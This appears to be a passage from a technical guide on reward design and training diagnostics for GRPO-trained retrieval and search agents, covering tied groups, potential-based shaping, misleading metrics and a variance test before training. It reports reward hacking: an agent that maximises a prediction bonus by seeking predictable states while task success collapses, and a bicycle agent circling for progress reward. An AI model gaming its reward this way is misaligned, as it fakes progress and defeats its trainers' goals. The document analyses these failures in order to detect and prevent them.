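Full-size advantages in tied groups are useful when the bonus identifies better searches, because the model learns from groups that would otherwise be wasted. They can do harm when the model can raise the bonus without doing the job, and reducing the bonus's weight doesn't prevent this in tied groups. In the sample from Huang and colleagues, coverage with prerequisites differed within 63 of the 332 tied groups, so the effect was limited. Adding this coverage to the reward still improved the agent.

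Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a much worse outcome. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, each agent also predicted facts about its next observation, such as its location, and earned a bonus of 0.1 times any improvement in prediction accuracy over the previous step. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing the task earned 10.

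The 4-billion-parameter agent completed 49.5% of tasks when trained without the prediction bonus and 1.0% when trained with it. Its predictions became perfectly accurate as its success rate fell to zero. When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed mainly in the small bonus, and GRPO scaled that difference up. The agent drifted towards familiar situations that were easy to predict, which led to more failed groups and gave the bonus more influence. Bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same size, and all three led to collapse.

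The amplification was unusually strong because Wang's training code compared up to 200 individual steps at once. That allowed advantages of 5 to 9, whereas comparing four whole attempts can't produce an advantage above about 1.7. But the failure depended on dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the agent completed 51.6% of tasks when trained with the bonus and 52.6% when trained without it, so the bonus made little difference.

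Discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. Fading the bonus out slowly did not prevent collapse, as expected if the weight has little effect until it is nearly zero. Many of these conditions had only one run, but all eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the ordinary division failed.

A random bonus with the same variance, which the agent couldn't control, reduced success to 23.4% without causing a complete collapse. Noise alone therefore did serious damage, though less than a bonus the agent could exploit.

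The same cancellation works in the other direction for an upstream component. When the cleaner intermediate reward is tied, a noisy end-task reward contributes all of its noise, even with a small weight. Suppose a team trains a graph builder mainly on passage recall and adds answer F1 with a weight of 0.01 to keep it connected to the end task. In the *Anna Karenina* example, all four graphs retrieved the right passage, so recall is tied and the rewards differ only because of the wording of the answers. GRPO then gives "Clarence Brown" an advantage of +1.59, the same as if F1 were the whole reward.

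### When does a bonus change the goal?

Bonuses for progress have long led to unintended behavior. Klassen (2016) describes an example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

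In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. It assigns every state a number, called its potential Φ, and pays for the change in potential at each step:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Riding away from the goal now loses as much reward as riding towards it gains, so with γ at 1 a full circle earns nothing. By the theorem, a behaviour is best with the bonus if and only if it is best without it.

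Evidence coverage seems to fit this formula. If Φ is the share of the evidence found so far, each search earns the increase it produces. But Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the guarantee depends on what happens at the end. When the bonuses over an attempt of N steps are added up, the potentials in the middle cancel:

total with bonuses = original total + γ^N × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

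The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which behaviour is best. The final potential depends on the agent's actions, so it must be zero in every attempt for the guarantee to hold.

A bonus equal to final coverage breaks that condition. Coverage starts at 0, so with γ at 1 the bonuses add up to the coverage at the end, and the agent keeps them. Suppose one way of searching leads to an F1 of 0.6 with half the evidence, and another to an F1 of 0.5 with all of it. With a weight of 0.25 on coverage, the total rewards are 0.725 and 0.75, so the search that leads to the worse answer gets the higher reward.

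Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, because the last step would cancel the earlier bonuses and each attempt's bonuses would add up to zero. The bonuses could still help a method that credits steps separately, but they would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, which uses one total per attempt.

*InfoAgent* rewards every correct answer more than any incorrect one, but this doesn't restore the guarantee either. With λ at 0.9, an agent that answers half its questions correctly and finds every entity for the others earns 0.95 on average, while an agent that answers 60% correctly and finds no entities for the rest earns 0.60.

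Wang's prediction bonus also looks like a change in potential, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its potential depends on the agent's own predictions. The theorem also doesn't cover the credit that Huang and colleagues gave to individual searches, since they standardised it at each search and never subtracted it later. Their method is instead supported by its results, as average F1 rose on all seven question sets when they credited coverage to the search.

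## What can reward and advantage curves reveal about a poor choice?

Most teams judge a reward during training by plotting the average reward and a few other numbers at every step. Tsang and colleagues used two such curves to argue that F1 was a poor reward for their graph builder. One curve is no evidence for this claim, and the other is weak evidence. The claim is probably still right, since the F1-rewarded builders also did worse in the final tests.

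### The curves in AutoGraph-R1

With F1 as the reward, the average reward fluctuated from step to step with no clear upward trend. A second curve, labelled "advantage gain", stayed flat around zero. Tsang and colleagues read this as confirmation that the builder couldn't find a consistent direction for improvement.

With the intermediate rewards, the average reward climbed. The advantage curve for deducibility drifted to a small negative value, although its title is "Positive advantage gain". According to the caption, this happened because the estimates of a value function (another name for a critic) rose faster than the builder improved. But Tsang and colleagues trained the builder with GRPO, which they chose partly because it has no value function.

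They don't define advantage gain. If it is the average advantage, as their explanation suggests, the curve would lie near zero whether training was succeeding or failing.

### Why GRPO's average advantage is always zero

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so the advantages in a group of G outputs cancel:

sum of advantages = (sum of rewards − G × mean reward) / standard deviation = 0

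The rewards in a group of G outputs sum to G times their mean, so their differences from the mean sum to zero, and so do the advantages. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The average advantage over outputs is therefore zero at every step, and it would be zero even if the rewards were assigned at random.

A model can still be learning when its average advantage is zero. In the *Jaws* group, the advantages of +1.41 and −1.41 sum to zero, but the first makes graph A more likely and the second makes graph D less likely.

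The average can move away from zero if the software takes it over tokens instead of outputs, because long outputs then count for more. Suppose two graphs have an advantage of +1 and are 100 tokens long, and two have an advantage of −1 and are 300 tokens long:

average over tokens = (100 + 100 − 300 − 300) / 800 = −0.5

In general, this average equals the covariance between advantage and length, divided by the mean length. A negative value means that lower-scoring outputs tend to be longer. Even a weak correlation can move the average slightly below zero. If advantages have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 25% of their mean, and the correlation between the two is −0.2, the average over tokens is −0.05. Such a correlation might explain the negative curve under deducibility, though nobody has checked whether the lower-scoring graphs were longer.

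The value of the training loss can't show whether the model is improving either. In the formula that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives for TRL, a widely used training library, each token's advantage is multiplied by a probability ratio that equals 1 when the model makes one update per batch. Without a drift penalty, the loss is then the negative of the average advantage over tokens. The model still learns from the loss's gradient.

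walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* nevertheless recommends tracking the mean advantage for "sign flips or collapse". This makes sense for PPO, whose baseline comes from a critic. If the critic's predictions are too low, the average advantage is positive until the critic catches up. (PPO software that standardises advantages over the whole batch removes this signal too.)

### Jagged reward curves

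The average reward at least measures something that can improve. Its ups and downs, however, come largely from the questions, because every step uses different ones and some are much harder than others. Suppose each step uses 32 prompts, whose average rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the step's average is then

0.4 / √32 = 0.07

so two neighbouring points will typically differ by about 0.1 even if the model hasn't changed at all.

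Noise in the reward adds little to this variation. With groups of eight and the made-up noise used earlier, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for each output. Averaged over 256 outputs, it shrinks to about 0.02 and raises the total standard error only from 0.071 to 0.073. The same noise can still flip the signs of many advantages, because each advantage depends on one output's reward. The smoothness of the reward curve is therefore a poor guide to how noisy the reward is.

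The missing upward trend under F1 is better evidence than the jaggedness, but a successful run might have looked much the same. Training on the intermediate rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter builder's average test F1 by 1.4 to 3.0 points, or at most 0.03 on F1's scale from 0 to 1. If the F1 reward had produced a similar gain in training, the example's step-to-step error of 0.07 would have hidden it. A rise of 0.03 would reach three standard errors only if the average of 100 early steps were compared with the average of 100 late steps. Tsang and colleagues don't report how many questions each step used, so the real error may have been larger or smaller.

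Filtering can also distort the curve. If the software discards tied groups before computing the average, it drops the questions that the model always gets right. With groups of eight, a 0/1 reward and equally hard questions, a true success rate of 95% would appear as 85%.

Scoring the same held-out questions at regular intervals removes the effect of changing prompts, because differences in difficulty cancel. If the change in F1 per question has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average change over 500 questions has a standard error of 0.013. These questions should be scored on the end task even when the training reward is an intermediate one, since the fault in *MemRetriever*'s similarity reward showed only in the final answers.

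### Spread and ties within groups

For GRPO, what matters is how much rewards vary among outputs for the same prompt, but the `reward_std` value in a training log may measure something else. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes it as the standard deviation over the full batch. An earlier version described it as the average standard deviation within groups, and the documentation for swift, another training library, still defines it that way.

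Rewards can vary across a batch without varying within any group. Suppose all eight graphs for one question get a reward of 1 and all eight for another get 0. The standard deviation over the batch is 0.5, which looks like enough variation to learn from, but it is 0 within each group, so neither question produces an update.

TRL also logs `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of samples whose group is tied. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generation models, treats a share that stays above 0.5 as a sign that the reward has saturated or that the tasks are badly matched to the model. It also recommends watching the average within-group spread, which usually starts falling before the share of ties jumps. The 0.5 threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a rising share of ties can also result from successful training, as it did in the *RAGEN-2* runs.

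A low share of ties isn't evidence in favour of F1 either. F1 didn't give the four graphs in the *Anna Karenina* group the same score, although they were equally good. These metrics can show that a reward has too little variance, but they can't distinguish useful variance from noise.

### Answers, length and truncation

An average score can fall because the model gets worse at its job or because it stops doing it. It helps to split the score:

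accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answered

If an agent goes from answering 90% of questions to answering 70%, and half of its answers are right in both cases, its accuracy drops from 45% to 35% without any loss of skill. The search agent that stopped answering under F1 showed this pattern. For an upstream component, the equivalent of the answer rate is the share of outputs that the next component can use, such as graphs that parse as valid JSON.

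Plotting output length alongside the reward is useful. In AutoGraph-R1, the Llama graph builders tended to repeat triples, which made their average output length fluctuate a lot. TRL logs the average, shortest and longest output lengths and the share of outputs that hit the limit, so this kind of failure is easy to spot. A modest change in length is harder to interpret, because rewarding passage recall shortened one builder's graphs and lengthened another's, and both builders improved.

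### Large gradients and drift from the starting model

The gradient norm and the KL divergence can also show signs of a coming collapse. The gradient norm measures how steeply the training objective changes with the weights, and so how strongly a batch pushes the weights to change. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its own outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

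*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked reward and advantage while training two versions of a search agent that writes its own answers. One version was rewarded only for exact match and correct format, so every search in an attempt got the same credit. For the other, a frozen language model used the reference answer to label each search in the finished attempt good or bad. This version's advantage was three-quarters the usual GRPO advantage and one-quarter credit for good searches.

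The agent trained on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 steps, with abnormal swings in the gradient norm and the divergence. With the extra credit, both stayed stable and the agent kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the outcome reward, which gives full credit to a useless search if the attempt ended well. They argue that such errors push the model further and further from its starting point until it fails. In a sample of 20 attempts, labelling each search by the outcome agreed less with human judgement than any other method they tried, while the best judge model agreed with human judgement about 80% of the time.

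The proposed explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The stable version also gave the outcome advantage a weight of 0.75 instead of 1, which may have made the updates more stable by itself. Some of the lead in average exact match at 7 billion parameters (38.4% against 35.3%) could also come from longer training, because the score reported for a collapsed run is from its last checkpoint before the collapse.

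The same project is a warning against choosing a reward by how fast its curve rises. More weight on the search labels made the reward climb faster early on, yet the lowest of the three weights they tested, 0.25, gave the best results for every model. (The credit for good searches is never negative, so the average advantage in this method is above zero by design, and that isn't a sign of progress either.)

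A jump in the gradient norm can also have a cause unrelated to the reward. Training software often uses one program to generate text and another to compute the updates. Hugging Face explains that rounding and hardware can lead the two to assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The model then learns from samples that a slightly different model produced, which biases the gradient and can destabilise training. TRL corrects for this by default when vLLM, a fast text generator, produces the samples. The FAQ for verl, a reinforcement learning library, links a high gradient norm to the same kind of mismatch.

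### What the software leaves out by default

TRL logs the divergence from the starting model only if the drift penalty's weight is above zero, and the default is zero. *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to verl's settings and metrics, lists that library's drift penalties as off by default, along with its calculation of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. verl tests the model before training starts, but it doesn't test regularly during training unless someone sets a frequency.

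The name `actor/ppo_kl` can also mislead. *core concepts*, a guide to a training setup built on verl, explains that this metric is the divergence between the old and new versions of the model in an update. It can stay small at every step while the model moves far from its starting point.

The mean advantage, by contrast, is often available. Hugging Face doesn't list it among TRL's metrics, but ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, which adapts a function from verl, reports the mean, maximum and minimum of the advantages. The function works from token-level data, so length may well affect the mean. A team that relies on the defaults could therefore have a mean-advantage curve, which can't show failure, but lack the held-out score needed to detect it.

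Before a long run, it helps to turn on regular tests and save some of the outputs. In verl, the setting for the folder where they are saved is empty by default. Reading the highest-scoring outputs from time to time is the most direct way to see what the model is learning from a reward.

### Reasoning that no longer depends on the question

Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for a model's drift into stock phrases. Reward, entropy and format checks can all miss it. For example, a query writer might begin every attempt with some version of "I should break this into parts and search for each one", but its entropy stays high if it keeps varying the wording.

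To detect reasoning that ignores the prompt, they take a batch of prompts and the reasoning the model wrote for each. They compute how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in the batch, and count how often the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, such reasoning would match its own prompt only by chance, about 1.6% of the time. The test needs no labels or second model.

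In the training runs, the matching score fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Later runs varied the drift penalty, the bonus for varied output and the filter on reward variance. In a comparison of these runs, one version of the matching score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. Entropy had a slightly negative correlation, between −0.11 and −0.14.

A correlation of 0.39 is useful but far from decisive. In one experiment from the same paper, on the box-pushing game Sokoban, the matching measure dropped from 0.83 to 0.20 even though success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% when training kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each prompt. A fall in the measure is a good reason to read the model's reasoning, but not enough to conclude that the reward is a poor choice.

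Formatting and reasoning length are easier to check, but they were worse signs of collapse. Runs could keep almost perfect formatting while their reasoning hardly depended on the prompt. Reasoning became shorter in all eight settings that Wang and colleagues plotted, including a Sokoban run with the variance filter, which improved results, so shortening can't be a reliable sign of collapse.

The matching test would be too easy for a graph builder to pass if applied to its graphs, because they contain names copied from the documents. The test suits components that reason before they write a query or choose what to remember.

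### From a symptom to the next check

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, and the reward is only one of them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is jagged and has no trend | Changing prompts, reward noise, too many ties, or a learning rate that is too low | Score a fixed set of questions at several checkpoints |
| Most groups are tied | Questions too easy or too hard, or a reward with too few levels | See whether the tied groups mostly succeed or mostly fail |
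| Reward rises but the held-out end-task score doesn't | Reward hacking, or a reward that ranks outputs wrongly | Read the highest-scoring outputs and compare their ranking with final answers |
| End-task score falls along with the answer rate | The model has stopped answering, or its format has broken | Measure accuracy on answered questions only |
| Outputs often hit the length limit | Repetition or padding | Count repeated triples, queries or sentences |
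| Reasoning looks alike across prompts | Template collapse | Match reasoning to prompts, and look at the within-group spread |
| Gradient norm and divergence jump | Reward noise, updates that are too large, or a mismatch between generation and training software | Compare both programs' probabilities for the same tokens |
| GRPO's mean advantage moves away from zero | An average over tokens, with length related to reward | Plot length against reward within groups |

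### A test to run before training

Before training starts, a team can estimate how much of a reward's variance is useful, which none of these curves measures. The team can take several outputs for the same prompt, run the frozen parts of the system several times on each, and check whether the scores differ more between outputs than between repeated runs on one output.

Suppose a team is choosing between F1 and passage recall as the reward for a graph builder. It picks 100 questions and has the untrained builder write eight graphs for each. The frozen system then produces six answers from each graph. Greedy decoding would give the same answer every time for the same input, so each run changes something that shouldn't matter, such as passage order, the wording of the answer prompt or the sampling seed.

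These are four of the graphs for one question, with made-up scores. The advantages treat the four as a group.

| Graph | F1 of first answer | Advantage | Average F1 of six answers | Advantage | Passage recall | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.70 | +1.4 | 1 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.80 | +1.67 | 0.55 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.35 | −1.4 | 0 | −1.41 |

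Graph A is the best on average, but its first answer happened to score badly. With one answer per graph, F1 would make graph A less likely and graph B much more likely. Passage recall would reinforce graph A.

One question proves nothing, so the team pools the variances over all 100. Suppose the six answers to the same graph have an average variance of 0.060. This is the noise in a single F1 score. Suppose also that the average scores of the eight graphs for a question have a variance of 0.025. Part of that is leftover noise, because each average rests on only six answers:

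leftover noise = 0.060 / 6 = 0.010

useful variance = 0.025 − 0.010 = 0.015

useful share of a single F1 score = 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.060) = 20%

The square root of 20% is 0.45, which is the estimated correlation between a single F1 score and a graph's true worth.

The team then tests the candidate reward, passage recall, by correlating it with the average F1 of the six answers. GRPO compares outputs only within a question, so the team first subtracts each question's mean from both measures. Otherwise, recall and F1 would both be high on easy questions and low on hard ones, and the correlation would look strong even if recall didn't help distinguish two graphs for the same question.

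Suppose this correlation is 0.54. It understates recall's quality because the averages still contain noise. Only 0.015 of their 0.025 variance is useful, so even a perfect measure of worth would reach a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77. Dividing 0.54 by 0.77 gives a corrected correlation of 0.70. In this example recall is the better guide, because F1's correlation is only 0.45. If recall's corrected correlation had been 0.30, F1 would have been the better choice despite being noisy.

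The share of tied groups should be reported with these figures. Recall might rank graphs well when their scores differ but give tied scores on most questions. Training would then be slow but still move in the right direction. Harder questions or a finer reward would address this, whereas a low correlation calls for a different reward.

The test takes little compute compared with training. It uses 800 graphs and 4,800 answers. A training run with 32 questions per step and eight graphs per question would use that many graphs in about three steps and, if trained on F1, that many answers in about 19 steps. With 100 questions, the standard error on the useful variance of 0.015 would be very roughly 0.001, which is precise enough for a choice as clear as this one. Detecting a difference of a few hundredths between two correlations would take more questions.

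The test's main weakness is that it counts errors shared by all six runs as useful variance. Using two different answer writers exposes some of these errors. Running the questions without retrieved material shows which ones the answer writer can answer from memory, and the team can drop those. If wording is a concern, a judge that accepts differently worded answers is a better end-task measure than F1, because averaging can't remove a wording habit that appears in every run.

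The same outputs can help in choosing a filter. One computes the variance of the candidate reward on each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of those variances by their mean. Wang and colleagues found that filtering prompts by reward variance helped when this ratio was high (a gain of 4.6 points at 1.29 and 3.2 points at 1.16) and hurt when it was low (a loss of 5.0 points at 0.33). A high ratio means that some prompts have much more variance than others, so the filter can distinguish between them. The pattern rests on three settings. The ratio also uses total variance, so it means little for a reward that the first part of the test has shown to be mostly noise.

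The results apply to the version of the builder that wrote the graphs. As training continues, the builder stops making its most obvious mistakes and its outputs become more alike. The useful variance shrinks, while the answer writer's noise stays about the same. A reward that passes the test at the start can therefore fail later. Repeating the test on a checkpoint halfway through training would show whether it has.
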